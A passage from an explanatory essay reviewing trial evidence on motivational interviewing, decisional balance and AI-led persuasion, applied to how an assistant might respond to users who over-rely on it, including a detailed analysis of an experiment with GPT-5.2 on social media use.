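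Unfortunately, we can learn little about MI itself from this, because the therapists combined it with cognitive behavioural therapy, which works on habits of thought and behaviour, and with acceptance and commitment therapy, which helps people tolerate feelings such as boredom and act on their values. Participants had at least eight sessions of about an hour, plus help with social problems such as debt. It is also easy to do better than a waiting list, since people who expect treatment in four weeks have little reason to cut down before then.

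The improvement seems to have lasted. In *A 2-year follow-up analysis of individuals with internet use disorders* (Dieris-Hirche, Nikofor and colleagues, 2025), the 116 people who replied had, on average, no more symptoms than at the end of treatment. By then the waiting group had also received the treatment, so the researchers had no untreated group for comparison. About half of those who replied had also received other psychiatric or psychological care since the treatment.

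A Turkish trial tested something closer to MI alone and reported a far larger effect. In *The effect of motivational interviewing on internet addiction and digital game addiction*, Seyhan Şahin and Ayaz-Alkaya (2026) assigned 90 pupils aged 14 and 15 to six weekly group sessions or to none. On an internet addiction scale from 12 to 60, the MI group's average fell from 54 to 35 over six months, while the other group's stayed at about 54. The difference is almost four standard deviations, about eight times the largest effect in the Cochrane table. If it were real, the average pupil in the MI group would have scored lower than practically everyone in the other group.

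Counselling almost never has an effect of that size. The pupils rated themselves, and after six weeks of discussing gaming with one of the researchers, they may have known which answers the researchers hoped for. The school did not allow recordings, so nobody could check what happened in the sessions. When the researchers later offered the untreated pupils a webinar or online MI, none wanted either.

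*Preliminary Outcomes of a Five-Session Motivation-Centered Program for Internet Gaming Disorder* (Zhou, Morita and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in China of a group programme that addressed students' motives for gaming but was not MI proper. The effect was large at the end of the programme (an SMD of about 1), partly because symptoms had temporarily risen in the comparison group. A month later, the difference was about a third as large and no longer statistically significant. The researchers randomised 63 students but could analyse only 44, and they left out anyone in the programme who attended fewer than four of the five sessions.

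### Why the results vary so much

Reviewers often measure disagreement between trials with I², the share of the variation in results that chance does not explain. It was 86% for physical activity in the back pain review, so the average of 0.57 is a poor guide to what the next trial would find. A prediction interval is more direct, because it estimates the range in which the effect in a new setting would probably fall. *The effectiveness of psychosocial interventions for reducing problematic substance use*, a review of studies with homeless people, gives an average reduction of 0.27 standard deviations from MI, with a prediction interval from a reduction of 2.07 to an increase of 1.53. The width of that interval mostly reflects a lack of evidence, since the estimate is based on only three studies.

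The results may vary partly because some of the counselling was not really MI. Only one of the eight back pain trials used a validated measure of fidelity (how closely the counsellor kept to the method), and the Cochrane reviewers ask future researchers to report fidelity so that reviews can include only genuine MI. If many counsellors slipped into lecturing, the averages understate what good MI can do. An assistant leaves a transcript of every conversation, so its developers can and should check its fidelity.

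The amount of counselling also varied widely. Sessions in the Cochrane trials lasted from 10 minutes to almost two and a half hours, and clients had between one and nine sessions, with one being the most common. More sessions are not clearly better. The back pain trials with three sessions or fewer had about the same average effect as those with four or more, though only two trials had three or fewer.

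The comparison group probably matters at least as much. The webcam treatment looked very effective compared with a waiting list, while the telephone counselling made no detectable difference compared with a brochure and a long interview. The treatments and the people differed too, so these two trials cannot show how much the comparison group mattered, but the Cochrane table shows a similar pattern across dozens of trials.

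A designer should therefore distrust any test that compares MI only with an assistant that ignores the complaint. If MI works as well in an assistant as it does when counsellors deliver it, the user with the shirts might ask one or two fewer questions out of every 20. One sentence of friendly advice, or a weekly count of the questions they had asked, might achieve the same reduction with less effort, so a fair test would compare MI with both.

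## Choosing how far to steer the conversation

An assistant that listens well must still decide whether to steer a dependent user towards relying on it less. There is good evidence that steering changes what people say in a conversation, but much weaker evidence that it changes what they do afterwards. The decision therefore depends largely on what the user has asked for.

### The theory behind steering

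Miller and Rose's technical hypothesis is that MI works through a chain of causes. A skilled counsellor draws out more change talk and less sustain talk. When clients say that they want to change and that they can, they begin to commit themselves, which makes them more likely to change. Miller and Rose's relational hypothesis is that the counsellor's empathy and respect also help clients change, whether or not the clients argue for change, much as Rogers expected.

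For the user with the shirts, the technical route might start with the assistant asking what bothered them about checking today. The user says "I felt stupid asking about socks", then "I could have just picked a pair", and eventually "I'll pick tomorrow's myself". On the relational route, feeling understood might be enough.

### Counsellors influence what clients say

The evidence is strongest for the first link in the chain, that a clinician's style affects how clients respond. Miller and Rose cite a 1985 study in which clinicians switched between directing and reflecting within a session, and clients' resistance rose and fell with each switch, which differences between clients cannot explain. *Client language as a mediator of motivational interviewing* reports that, in sessions coded remark by remark, change talk tended to follow clinicians' remarks that were consistent with MI, and sustain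 talk tended to follow remarks that were not.

The direction of a question strongly affects the reply. *Active Ingredients and Mechanisms of Change in Motivational Interviewing for Medication Adherence* analyses 66 sessions with people who had schizophrenia. When therapists asked about not taking medication, patients replied with sustain talk 58% of the time and change talk 8% of the time. When therapists asked about both sides, patients replied with change talk 36% of the time and sustain talk 19% of the time. Part of this difference is people answering the question they were asked. More surprisingly, when therapists affirmed patients or stressed that the choice was theirs, patients gave a neutral reply about nine times in ten.

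*A Meta-Analysis of Motivational Interviewing Process* (Magill, Apodaca and colleagues, 2018) tested the whole chain by combining 36 studies with 3,025 participants. It measured each link as a correlation from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relationship. "Later risk behaviour" in the table is mostly drinking or drug use at follow-up, so a positive correlation with it means a worse outcome.

| Link | Correlation |
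|---|---|
| MI-consistent skills and change talk | 0.55 |
| MI-consistent skills and sustain talk | 0.40 |
| MI-inconsistent behaviour and sustain talk | 0.16 |
| MI-consistent share of the counsellor's behaviour and change talk's share of the client's talk | 0.11 |
| Change talk's share and later risk behaviour | −0.16 |
| Amount of sustain talk and later risk behaviour | 0.19 |
| Amount of change talk and later risk behaviour | not significant |

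Counsellors who used more MI skills heard more of both kinds of talk, probably because the first three rows use simple counts and longer sessions contain more of everything. The shares avoid this problem but support the theory only weakly. If talk were the only route from skill to behaviour, the correlation between skill and behaviour would be the product of the two links, 0.11 × 0.16, or about 0.02, which is close to zero.

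The true links may be stronger, because most of these counsellors had been trained for a trial and differed little in skill. *Mechanisms of Action of Brief Alcohol Interventions Remain Largely Unknown* (Gaume, McCambridge and colleagues, 2014) describes a small study of student drinkers in which counsellors averaged 6.92 out of 7 for empathy. A study cannot show that empathy matters if every counsellor has the same amount of it. This may be why Magill and colleagues found no support for the relational hypothesis, which they recommend testing in ordinary practice.

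One trial in Gaume's review deliberately used a wider range of counsellors, 18 people from beginners to MI experts. Young men whose sessions scored high on MI skill later did better than men who had no counselling, while those whose sessions scored low did not. So skill probably matters, though the trial does not show which part of it does.

### Why sustain talk is the better warning

Clients' arguments against changing (sustain talk) predict failure, but their arguments for changing (change talk) do not predict success, which seems odd. *Temporal pathways of change in two randomized controlled trials* (Singla, Hollon and colleagues, 2019) found the same pattern among 50 harmful drinkers in Goa, India, who were offered up to four sessions with lay counsellors. The researchers rated the counsellor in the first session, counted the client's statements in the second and measured drinking three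 months after enrolment. Men who voiced less sustain talk drank less later. The amount of change talk made no detectable difference to later drinking and was unrelated to the amount of sustain talk.

General skills such as warmth and empathy seemed to help by reducing sustain talk, which suggests that the relational and technical routes overlap. But the analysis was exploratory, and the researchers used a looser significance threshold than usual (10% instead of 5%).

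One likely explanation is that some change talk is just politeness, since clients can usually tell what a counsellor hopes to hear. A client who says "Honestly, I like drinking" probably means it, because the counsellor hopes to hear the opposite. MI may add to the problem, because a skilled counsellor can draw change talk even from people who are not going to change. Users may be less polite to an assistant than to a counsellor, but this needs checking.

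Counting also gives "I'd quite like to stop" the same weight as "I'm stopping tonight". Paul Amrhein, the psycholinguist who studied the drug users in the earlier trial, rated the strength of each statement instead. Miller and Rose report that desire, ability, reasons and need predicted stronger commitment, but only the strength of commitment directly predicted whether clients stayed off drugs.

Growth in commitment to change during the session, especially towards the end, mattered most. Many clients who did well had begun by firmly committing to using drugs. A user who immediately says they will never ask about clothes again may therefore be less likely to change than one who commits gradually.

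Later studies only partly support this. Among problem gamblers, statements of commitment were the only kind of change talk that predicted gambling a year later. Among emergency department patients, statements about being able to change predicted drinking, but statements of commitment did not. In a preliminary meta-analysis, *Do what you say and say what you are going to do*, Magill, Bernstein and Hoadley (2019) conclude that some kinds of statement predict outcomes better than others. A designer should not treat a rising count of change talk as proof that an assistant is helping.

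### Why the correlations cannot settle the cause

Even a perfect correlation between stated commitment and behaviour would not show that saying the words causes the change. Miller and Rose doubt that chanting "I will change" a hundred times would do anything. They suspect that clients first decide privately, and that this decision then produces both the words and the new behaviour. They compare this to a couple's engagement, where the ring and announcements are signs of a decision the couple have already made.

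Sustain talk could likewise be only a sign of a worse problem. Researchers can adjust for how severe a problem was at the start, and *Client language as a mediator of motivational interviewing* reports that change talk still predicted outcomes after this adjustment. But researchers can adjust only for what they have measured, and a private decision is hard to measure.

Researchers can test the theory better by randomly assigning people to counselling with or without steering. If steering produces more change talk, the theory predicts that the steered group will also change their behaviour more.

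### Trials that removed the steering

*A randomized controlled trial of motivational enhancement therapy* (Sellman, Sullivan and colleagues, 2001) describes a trial with patients who had mild to moderate alcohol dependence at an alcohol clinic in Christchurch, New Zealand. After all the patients had attended a session of feedback and education, the researchers randomly assigned them to four sessions of motivational enhancement therapy (the version of MI used in Project MATCH), four sessions of non-directive reflective listening, or no further counselling.

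Six months after treatment ended, an interviewer who did not know which treatment people had received followed up 122 of them. The researchers counted patients as heavy drinkers if they had drunk ten or more standard drinks on at least six occasions since treatment. By this measure, 42.9% of the motivational group were heavy drinkers, compared with 62.5% of the reflective listening group and 65.0% of those with no further counselling. The groups did not differ in general functioning. In *A comparison of motivational interviewing with non-directive counselling*, Sellman, MacEwan and colleagues (2007) said they knew of no other randomised trial that had compared the two approaches directly.

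This trial is the best evidence that steering helps, but it is weaker than the reported p-value of 0.04 suggests, because that figure concerns the trial as a whole. The percentages fit groups of 42, 40 and 40 people, which would mean 18, 25 and 26 heavy drinkers. With those numbers, a simple test of motivational therapy against reflective listening alone gives a p-value of about 0.08, so a gap that large would turn up by chance about 8 times in 100 if the two worked equally well. The gap is also equivalent to an SMD of roughly 0.44, which is nearly as large as the biggest effect in the Cochrane table for MI against no treatment, and it would be surprising if steering alone achieved that.

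Two American trials found no such advantage. In one, published in *Motivational Interviewing*, Morgenstern, Kuerbis and colleagues (2012) randomly assigned 89 problem drinkers who wanted treatment to three groups. The first received full MI, the second received "spirit-only" MI, which kept the empathy and partnership but dropped the steering, and the third tried to change on their own. Full MI produced significantly more change talk than the spirit-only version, but after eight weeks all three groups had cut their drinking by the same amount.

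There was one hint in favour of steering. The full MI group cut down faster at first, and their extra change talk statistically accounted for their lead over the spirit-only group in the week after the first session. The researchers found this only by looking through the data afterwards, so it needs confirming.

Morgenstern, Kuerbis and colleagues repeated the experiment with 139 drinkers, and *Dismantling motivational interviewing* (2017) again reports equal reductions in all three groups. Recovery Research Institute's *Testing the active ingredients of motivational interviewing to reduce alcohol use* gives the details. Everyone received brief advice about their drinking, and the full MI and spirit-only groups also had four counselling sessions of 45 to 60 minutes. On average, participants went from about 30 drinks a week to 25, with or without counselling. Raters confirmed that full MI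 involved more steering, and they also found more change talk in it. They rated the spirit-only counsellors higher for empathy.

People who were more committed at the start drank less later, whichever group they were in. Drinking was 4% lower for each extra point of commitment on a scale from 0 to 8. That fits the idea that commitment is a sign of change and that counselling adds little to it. The trial did not generally support the theory that MI helps most when motivation is low.

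### How the results might fit together

The people in the trials differed. Morgenstern's team recruited through advertisements for people who wanted to cut down, and most were employed graduates. Many had probably already decided to drink less, so steering would have made little difference to them. They also reported their drinking twice a day for several weeks, which can itself help people cut down. Reporting did not reduce their drinking in the first week, before treatment, but it may have done so later in combination with the advice.

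Sellman's team in New Zealand also measured drinking later than Morgenstern's, six months after treatment instead of at the end of it, so only Sellman's team could have detected a benefit that took months to appear. Such a delay seems unlikely, though, because the benefits of MI usually fade with time.

The American trials were also too small to rule out a modest benefit. With about 46 people in each group, a simple comparison in the second trial would have had an 80% chance of detecting an SMD of about 0.6. The researchers' repeated measurements would make the trial somewhat more sensitive, but probably not enough to detect the small effects typical of MI.

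It is also hard to remove steering completely. DiBlasi, Tafrate and Kassinove, in *Core Mechanisms of Change in Motivational Interviewing*, gave 72 students with high levels of anger one session of full MI, spirit-only MI or education about anger. They then asked the students to start a daily breathing exercise online, and the groups did not differ in how many did. Independent raters could not tell the two kinds of MI apart on empathy or direction, so the experiment hardly tested steering.

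What a counsellor avoids may matter most. Gaume's review describes an analysis of emergency department sessions, which found that avoiding behaviour that conflicts with MI mattered more than using MI techniques often. Miller and Rose cite a finding that clients prone to anger and reactance did badly with counsellors who broke the rules of MI. A good non-directive counsellor avoids confrontation just as well as a good MI counsellor does, which would explain why the two often get similar results.

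The trials suggest that steering adds little on average for people who already want to change, though it may help some people start sooner. An assistant that only listened carefully would probably do almost as well, and the evidence gives no reason to steer a person who has not asked for it.

### Typed conversations

All of these counsellors spoke with their clients, but people often type to an assistant. *Impact of Computer-Mediated Versus Face-to-Face Motivational-Type Interviews on Participants' Language* (Llanes, Amastae et al., 2025) compared the two formats with 150 university students who had mixed feelings about how much cannabis they used. Half talked to an interviewer in person, and half exchanged typed messages with an interviewer in the next room. No AI was involved. The interviewers used the same script in both formats, with empathy, reflections and equal numbers of questions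 about the benefits and drawbacks of cannabis.

| | Face to face | Typed |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 12.6 minutes | 37.5 minutes |
| Average word count | 2,011 | 1,016 |
| Average number of separate statements | 98 | 50 |

Typed interviews took three times as long and produced half as much material. But change talk made up about the same share of what students said, so people will evidently give reasons for changing when they type.

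Those reasons did little to predict what they did next. In the typed interviews, how strongly people committed was unrelated to their cannabis use two months later. In the face-to-face interviews, stronger commitment went with less use, but this could have been chance (p = 0.08). The difference between the formats was statistically significant, so typed commitment may be a poorer guide to behaviour than spoken commitment. If so, an assistant should not assume that a user who types "I'll choose my own shirt tomorrow" will do it.

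The study has clear limits as a guide to MI. The interviewers chose to stay neutral because the law on cannabis was changing. About a third of the students had never used cannabis, so for them change talk meant saying that they would not start. Only 112 students returned for the follow-up. Typed MI with steering might work better, but the study did not test it.

### Decisional balance

A counsellor can guide a conversation while staying neutral about what the client should choose. In 1772 Benjamin Franklin advised his friend, the chemist Joseph Priestley, to list the reasons for and against a choice in two columns over three or four days, then cross out reasons that cancelled each other. In the 1970s the psychologists Irving Janis and Leon Mann turned this kind of exercise into a counselling procedure. The procedure, now called decisional balance, gives equal attention to the advantages and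 disadvantages of changing and of staying the same.

An assistant might ask the user with the shirts how checking helps and harms them, then what would be good and bad about deciding alone. It would show as much interest in "I feel calmer" as in "I feel childish". A purely non-directive assistant would reflect whichever of these the user mentioned, but would not ask about the other.

Decisional balance is a poor way to encourage change. Gaume and colleagues describe three trials with American college students:

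- In a trial with 131 students, a 30-minute discussion of the pros and cons of drinking had no more effect than an assessment alone, and neither did a written version.
- In another trial, a basic MI session reduced drinking after a month compared with an assessment alone. The same session with a decisional balance exercise added did not.
- In a study of 47 men, drinking fell after they had discussed the pros and cons of drinking less. But after covering both sides, the interviewer explored each man's main reasons for cutting down, which is closer to MI.

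When counselling included the exercise, one meta-analysis found slightly fewer alcohol-related problems, but a later one by some of the same researchers found smaller reductions in drinking. Gaume and colleagues conclude that the exercise may do harm and cite later advice from William Miller and a colleague to leave it out when the aim is to help an ambivalent person change.

The theory's explanation is that asking an ambivalent person about the benefits of a habit produces sustain talk and reminds them why they keep it up. Nenkov and Gollwitzer found in experiments that weighing pros and cons made people less committed to a goal if they were still deciding whether to pursue it, but more committed if they had already decided, perhaps because they were defending their choice. A large experiment on social media use has since compared change-focused and balanced interviews led by an AI.

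None of this counts against decisional balance when the aim is a well-considered decision. A couple deciding whether to have children may need to talk through both sides, and a counsellor who makes them less keen on either option may still have helped them.

### When an assistant may take a side

Counsellors do not stay neutral about drunk driving, but they should generally stay neutral about whether a client donates a kidney or adopts a child. Health professionals call this deliberate neutrality equipoise, and a counsellor can practise it while privately holding an opinion. Relying on an assistant to choose shirts falls between these cases, because it could be reducing the user's confidence or could just be convenient.

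If the user has never expressed a wish to change, the case for neutrality is strong. The assistant does not know that the habit is harmful, and most people a detector flags will not be dependent. Steering would replace the user's idea of a good life with the designer's. It is also harder to argue with than a lecture, because the user may not realise that the assistant keeps returning to their complaints and passing over their reasons for being content. A biased counsellor affects a few dozen clients, but a popular assistant could push millions of people in the same direction, and the company behind it has an interest in which way they go.

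One objection is that an assistant cannot really be neutral, because picking a user's shirt every morning helps keep the habit going. That is true, but the user has not asked for help breaking the habit. A stronger objection is that some people are in serious trouble and do not say so. An assistant should not stay neutral about danger, but it should raise its concern openly instead of trying to lead the user to the same conclusion.

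Once the user says that they hate the habit and used to manage without it, changing it is their own goal, and steering lightly towards that goal respects their autonomy better than treating it as one opinion among several. Giving equal time to the comforts of checking would invite them to argue against something they have just said they want, and the decisional balance trials suggest that this can weaken their resolve.

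Still, a complaint is not always a request for help. Someone who says "I hate that I need you for this" may only be tired. The assistant can find out by asking, "Would you like to talk about cutting down, or just sort out Saturday?" The question also makes the steering explicit, because a user who chooses the first option knows the conversation's purpose. If they later say the habit suits them after all, the assistant should drop the subject.

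| What the user has said | How far to steer | Possible reply |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about their reliance | Not at all | An answer, perhaps with "Which way were you leaning?" |
| "Is it bad that I ask you everything?" | Explore both sides equally | "What do you get out of asking, and what does it cost you?" |
| "I hate doing this. I used to just decide." | Towards change, if they want to discuss it | "What do you miss about just deciding?" |
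| "From Monday I'm choosing my own clothes." | Help with the plan | "What will you do on Monday if you get stuck?" |

The second user has asked a real question and may conclude that the habit is fine. The fourth has already decided, and drawing out more reasons would waste their time and may even put them off, so the assistant should help them prepare for Monday.

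## Choosing between questions and advice: the social media experiment

When a user wants help cutting down on social media, an assistant can ask questions that draw out their reasons, as MI recommends, or tell them what to do. Four economists tested both approaches with an AI in December 2025. *Evaluating Behavioral Interventions at Scale with AI* (Chopra, Haaland and colleagues, 2026) reports that questions most increased people's desire to use social media less, but advice most reduced the time they said they spent on it.

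### Four conversations

The researchers recruited British and American adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and analysed the results of 2,719 of them. Participants were 41 years old on average and spent about three hours a day on seven apps, including TikTok, Instagram and YouTube. Most (82%) used the apps for longer than they thought ideal, and 64% felt at least somewhat addicted to one of them.

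Each person had a single conversation of about 14 minutes with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, by typing or by voice message. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of four versions:

- **Change-focused MI** asked about the drawbacks of social media and how it clashed with the person's values. If people defended their habits, it acknowledged this and returned to reasons for change.
- **Balanced MI** asked about benefits as well as drawbacks and gave them equal weight in its summaries, as in decisional balance.
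- **Direct persuasion** opened with research on the harms of social media, argued for cutting down, answered objections and pressed for a commitment.
- **The neutral interview** asked how people spent their mornings, afternoons and evenings. It served as the comparison.

The first three versions followed the same outline. After discussing social media, the model asked people to rate from 0 to 10 how important cutting down was to them and how confident they were that they could do it, and then helped them make a plan. Even the balanced version therefore ended with a plan to cut down, which makes it less neutral than a true decisional balance exercise.

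At each turn, the software gave the model general style guidelines, the conversation so far and an instruction for the next question, such as asking how well the person's habits fitted the life they wanted. This kept thousands of conversations comparable, but it also meant that everyone had to make a plan whether or not they were ready, as in the earlier trial with drug users.

### How each interviewer responds to a 5

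Suppose someone rates the importance of cutting down at 5 out of 10. Both MI versions ask, "Why is it a 5 and not a lower number like zero?" Almost any sensible answer is a reason to cut down. The balanced version then asks why the number is not 10, which brings out reasons to carry on.

The persuasion version doesn't ask for reasons. In a sample interview, it told a participant that a 5 "suggests you see some meaningful upside in cutting back" and asked for a specific, measurable plan. The participant offered to limit Twitter to an hour a day. The model replied that this might be too mild and suggested either two weeks without social media or about 30 minutes a day for three weeks. The participant chose 30 minutes and agreed to use a blocker, backed up by a passcode-protected timer. The model missed that the final rule covered only Twitter, even though the participant had also named Instagram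 as a major distraction.

In the sample interview for change-focused MI, the participant settled on a gentler plan. They often scrolled through weekend mornings and rated the importance of cutting down at 8 because the time felt wasted. When the model asked about past successes, they said they tended to give up on things, then remembered that they had gone whole months without alcohol. They decided to text their boyfriend good morning and then leave the phone alone for a few hours, relying only on willpower.

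In the balanced interview, the participant chose 7. They wanted to talk to their husband in the evenings instead of sitting beside him with a phone, but social media also cheered them up after bad days at work. They decided to avoid YouTube at weekends and keep it for work nights. At the end they said they hadn't realised how much they wanted to cut down, so hearing both sides doesn't always weaken a person's resolve.

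These are only three conversations, but the transcripts as a whole show a similar difference in planning. Specific rules or goals came up in nearly every persuasion interview and less often in the MI interviews.

The persuasion version was also more polite than its name suggests. It acknowledged the benefits of social media, offered choices and ended nearly every turn of the sample interview with a question. Participants rated it about as highly as change-focused MI as a partner in change. Its style was closer to firm coaching than to the confrontational counselling in Miller's 1993 experiment, so its success does not support lecturing people.

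### Whether the model followed its instructions

Participants noticed the differences between the versions. On a 12-item questionnaire, they rated the persuasion interviewer much higher than either MI interviewer for arguing, telling them what to do and pressuring them. The balanced interviewer scored highest for discussing pros and cons.

The researchers also had GPT-5.1 score all 1,369 MI transricpts on the four overall ratings in the MITI, the standard manual for judging MI counsellors. The averages ranged from 3.8 to 4.5 out of 5, where 4 counts as good. To check the scoring, they had GPT-5.1 rate 14 training transcripts that experts had already rated. Its ratings correlated with the experts' at 0.72 and were slightly lower on average.

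The balanced version was supposed to show equal interest in both sides, so it is puzzling that its average score for cultivating change talk, 4.21, was close to the change-focused version's 4.46. The planning stage may have moved it towards change, or GPT-5.1 may be poor at telling the two styles apart. The conversations did differ in content, since people in the balanced version mentioned about 50% more good points of social media.

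### Motivation, money and minutes

The table compares each version with the neutral interview. The first five rows are in standard deviations, so they can be read like SMDs. Bold results are statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Outcome | Change-focused MI | Balanced MI | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motivation to cut down, straight afterwards | **0.52** | **0.21** | **0.43** |
| Motivation to cut down, two weeks later | **0.15** | 0.07 | **0.16** |
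| Perceived costs of social media, straight afterwards | **0.45** | **0.13** | **0.20** |
| Perceived costs of social media, two weeks later | **0.17** | 0.05 | **0.12** |
| Belief that one's own use makes life worse | **0.27** | **−0.16** | 0.02 |
| Amount people would pay for an app blocker | **+$0.82** | +$0.15 | +$0.35 |
| Predicted use, minutes a day | **−25** | **−15** | **−39** |
| Reported use two weeks later, minutes a day | −11 | **−12** | **−24** |

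Change-focused MI did only slightly better than persuasion on motivation, and the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.10). Its advantage on perceived costs was much clearer. Drawbacks people had named themselves evidently impressed them more than research the model described, as MI's theory predicts. The balanced version left people thinking slightly better of their own social media use.

Payment choices are harder to fake than reports of motivation. People chose between a year of the app blocker Freedom and various sums of money, knowing that the researchers would carry out the choices of 100 of them. After the neutral interview, people valued the app at $3.00 on average. Change-focused MI raised this value by 27%, which suggests that people were not just being agreeable when they said they felt motivated.

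Change-focused MI raised motivation more than twice as much as balanced MI, but reported use fell by about the same amount in both groups. Morgenstern's team likewise found that extra change talk among drinkers did not lead to less drinking. The social media experiment is far more precise, because about 1,090 people from the two MI groups answered the follow-up survey. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in use runs from about 10 minutes a day in favour of change-focused MI to about 12 minutes against it. That is roughly a tenth of a standard deviation either way, so any advantage of change-focused MI was probably small.

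Persuasion and MI both reduced use modestly. People who had the neutral interview reported 188 minutes a day at follow-up. Compared with them, people in the persuasion group reported about 13% less use, and people in each MI group about 6% less. For someone who asks an assistant 20 questions a day, the same reductions would mean two or three fewer questions after persuasion and about one fewer after MI.

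### Guilt, shame and irritation

Change-focused MI made people feel much more determined and encouraged than the neutral interview did, by about 0.9 to 1.1 standard deviations. It also made them moderately more guilty and ashamed, but hardly more irritated or upset. Balanced MI had broadly similar effects, but it increased determination and encouragement less than change-focused MI did. Persuasion also encouraged people less than change-focused MI, and it irritated and upset them more than either form of MI.

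So reactance did appear, but persuasion still worked. The irritation may matter more outside a paid study, where an annoyed user can close the conversation.

The guilt and shame deserve as much attention because they came from the method that is supposed to be gentle. Some of the difference was unavoidable, since the comparison group talked about breakfast and school runs. But an interviewer who keeps asking about the drawbacks of a habit will make people feel worse about it, and the user with the shirts may already feel foolish. An assistant that draws out reasons for change should watch for self-criticism and stop adding to it.

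### Why advice changed behaviour more

Chopra and colleagues think persuasion reduced use more because it got people to make concrete plans and use technical tools, such as app blockers and phone settings, that don't depend on willpower. In the follow-up survey, people reported what they had tried in the previous two weeks. The table shows the percentage after the neutral interview, then the percentage-point difference for each other version. Bold again marks significance at the 5% level.

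| What people tried | Neutral interview | Change-focused MI | Balanced MI | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.1% | **−9.4** | −4.2 | **−8.5** |
| At least one behavioural strategy, such as a rule or willpower | 57.7% | **+11.0** | **+7.2** | **+9.3** |
| At least one technical tool | 38.4% | +5.4 | +2.2 | **+7.3** |

The figures for tools don't support the explanation very well. Persuasion and change-focused MI differ by only 1.9 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.55).

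It would also be far too small to explain the difference in minutes. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) describes a 2020 field experiment in which some American adults received a tool for setting their own daily limits on apps. The tool reduced their social media use, as measured by software on their phones, by 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks. Since 89% of those offered the tool used it, that is about 25 minutes for each person who did. If tools worked equally well in the AI experiment, an extra 1.9% of people using them would lower the group's average by about half a minute, while the gap between persuasion and change-focused MI was nearly 13 minutes.

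A better explanation is that persuasion led to stricter plans. The survey recorded whether people had used a tool or set a rule, but not how tight the limit was, so a 30-minute timer and a two-hour timer counted the same. The persuasion interviewer rejected an hour of Twitter as too mild, while the MI interviewer accepted "a few hours" away from the phone. People also expected to cut down most after persuasion, as they would if they had agreed to harder targets.

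*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) also found that changing minds and changing behaviour are separate tasks. AI models tried to persuade British adults to sign real petitions, and the conversations that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Giving facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of eight strategies for getting signatures, which it raised by 16 percentage points. Helping people plan when and how to act raised signatures by 21 points.

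That difference is small, and signing a petition takes a minute, whereas people have to resist a habit every day. Still, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause. Similarly, most people in the social media experiment already wanted to cut down, so they may have needed a workable plan more than further reasons to do so.

### How reliable the difference is

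The difference between the 24 minutes for persuasion and the 11 to 12 for MI is only narrowly statistically significant. The p-value is 0.039 against change-focused MI and 0.043 against balanced MI. Neither would meet the stricter threshold of 0.025 that researchers often use when they make two comparisons. Comparing persuasion with both MI groups together gives a p-value of about 0.02, by a rough calculation from the published figures. Persuasion probably reduced reported use more than MI did, but its advantage over change-focused MI could be anything from about 1 to 25 minutes.

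A bigger concern is that people reported their own use. The researchers advised them to check their phones first and offered iPhone owners money for screenshots, but only 444 people sent valid ones. The correlation between reported and recorded minutes was only 0.53, partly because Apple's "Social" category includes WhatsApp and leaves out YouTube and Reddit. This shows that people's answers had some basis in fact, but some groups may have been less honest than others. For example, someone who had promised to stay under 30 minutes might be more tempted to understate their use. There were too few screenshots to settle this.

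The researchers checked whether people who had guessed the study's aim responded differently. They found no significant difference in motivation or perceived costs, but did not report the same check for minutes.

Some people also dropped out. The paper gives the return rate as 84.5%, but its tables contain 2,130 people, or 78%. About 75% returned after persuasion, compared with 79% to 81% after the other conversations. That gap could be due to chance. But if the people who left were those the persuasion had annoyed, or those who had broken their rule, the 24-minute figure would make persuasion look more effective than it was.

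The follow-up also lasted only two weeks. Because the conversations took place from 18 to 20 December, those weeks included Christmas and New Year, when routines change and many people make resolutions. The timing affected all the groups, so it can't easily explain the differences between them, but the results might be different in ordinary weeks.

Motivation had already lost about two thirds of its initial gain in that time. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that the effects of AI persuasion faded substantially within months, and that an effect on donations was no longer detectable at follow-up. By contrast, Allcott and colleagues tested limits that users set themselves, without any AI conversation, and found a steady effect for 12 weeks. An assistant's designers should therefore test any conversation against a simple self-set limit.

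### From social media to the assistant itself

MI seems to work only for people who are already dissatisfied with how much they use social media. Chopra and colleagues split participants in half by the gap between their actual and ideal use at the start. In the half with the smaller gap, change-focused MI reduced reported use by 3 minutes and balanced MI by 5, neither distinguishable from zero. Persuasion reduced it by 20 minutes. In the half with the larger gap, the reductions were 20, 22 and 30 minutes, respectively. The 10-minute difference between persuasion and change-focused MI in that half could be due to chance (p = 0.39), although halving the sample also makes a real difference harder to detect.

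The user with the shirts belongs with the discontented half, for whom questions worked fairly well. Most users whom a detector flags would be less discontented. The results give a reason not to use persuasion on them, because it works well enough that a firm assistant could talk them out of a habit they hardly minded.

That did not seem to be the main effect here. Persuasion raised the share of people whose reported use was within five minutes of the ideal they had stated before the conversation, from about 8% to 13%. But an assistant will rarely have a previously stated ideal to go by.

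Another difference is that participants had agreed to take part in a study and were paid for it, so they had a reason to answer questions for fifteen minutes. Many of the German vocational students, by contrast, never took up the counselling they were offered. A user who only wanted to know about Saturday's party might answer one question and ignore the next.

The most important difference is that GPT-5.2 was not the product people were overusing, so it could criticise TikTok without seeming inconsistent. The experiment doesn't show whether users would trust an assistant more if it advised them to use it less, since that goes against its maker's interest, or would find the advice absurd.

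Advice is especially awkward for the user with the shirts, whose problem is letting the assistant decide. A strict rule from the assistant might lead the user to ask fewer questions but confirm their belief that they need to be told what to do. General confidence rose by 0.14 to 0.19 standard deviations after all three conversations about social media, so advice did not appear to undermine it. But the researchers measured this right after the conversation, in people who had not complained of being unable to decide for themselves.

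None of the four versions combined the questions about reasons used in MI with the push for a firm plan used in persuasion, though a counsellor using MI can offer advice where it fits. For the user with the shirts, that combination looks like the best to test. The assistant could ask why they want to choose for themselves, let them write the rule, and then check it for loopholes by asking whether it covers shoes, how long it lasts, and what they will do on the first morning when nothing looks right.

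## What other trials of automated motivational interviewing found

The social media experiment followed people for only two weeks after a single conversation. In Hong Kong, researchers gave people an MI chatbot for 12 weeks and followed up after nine months. Other teams have built chatbots for smokers, drinkers and people who want to eat better. Most of these studies report that people liked the chatbot or felt more motivated, but few can show that it changed anyone's behaviour.

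### Exercise and diet in Hong Kong

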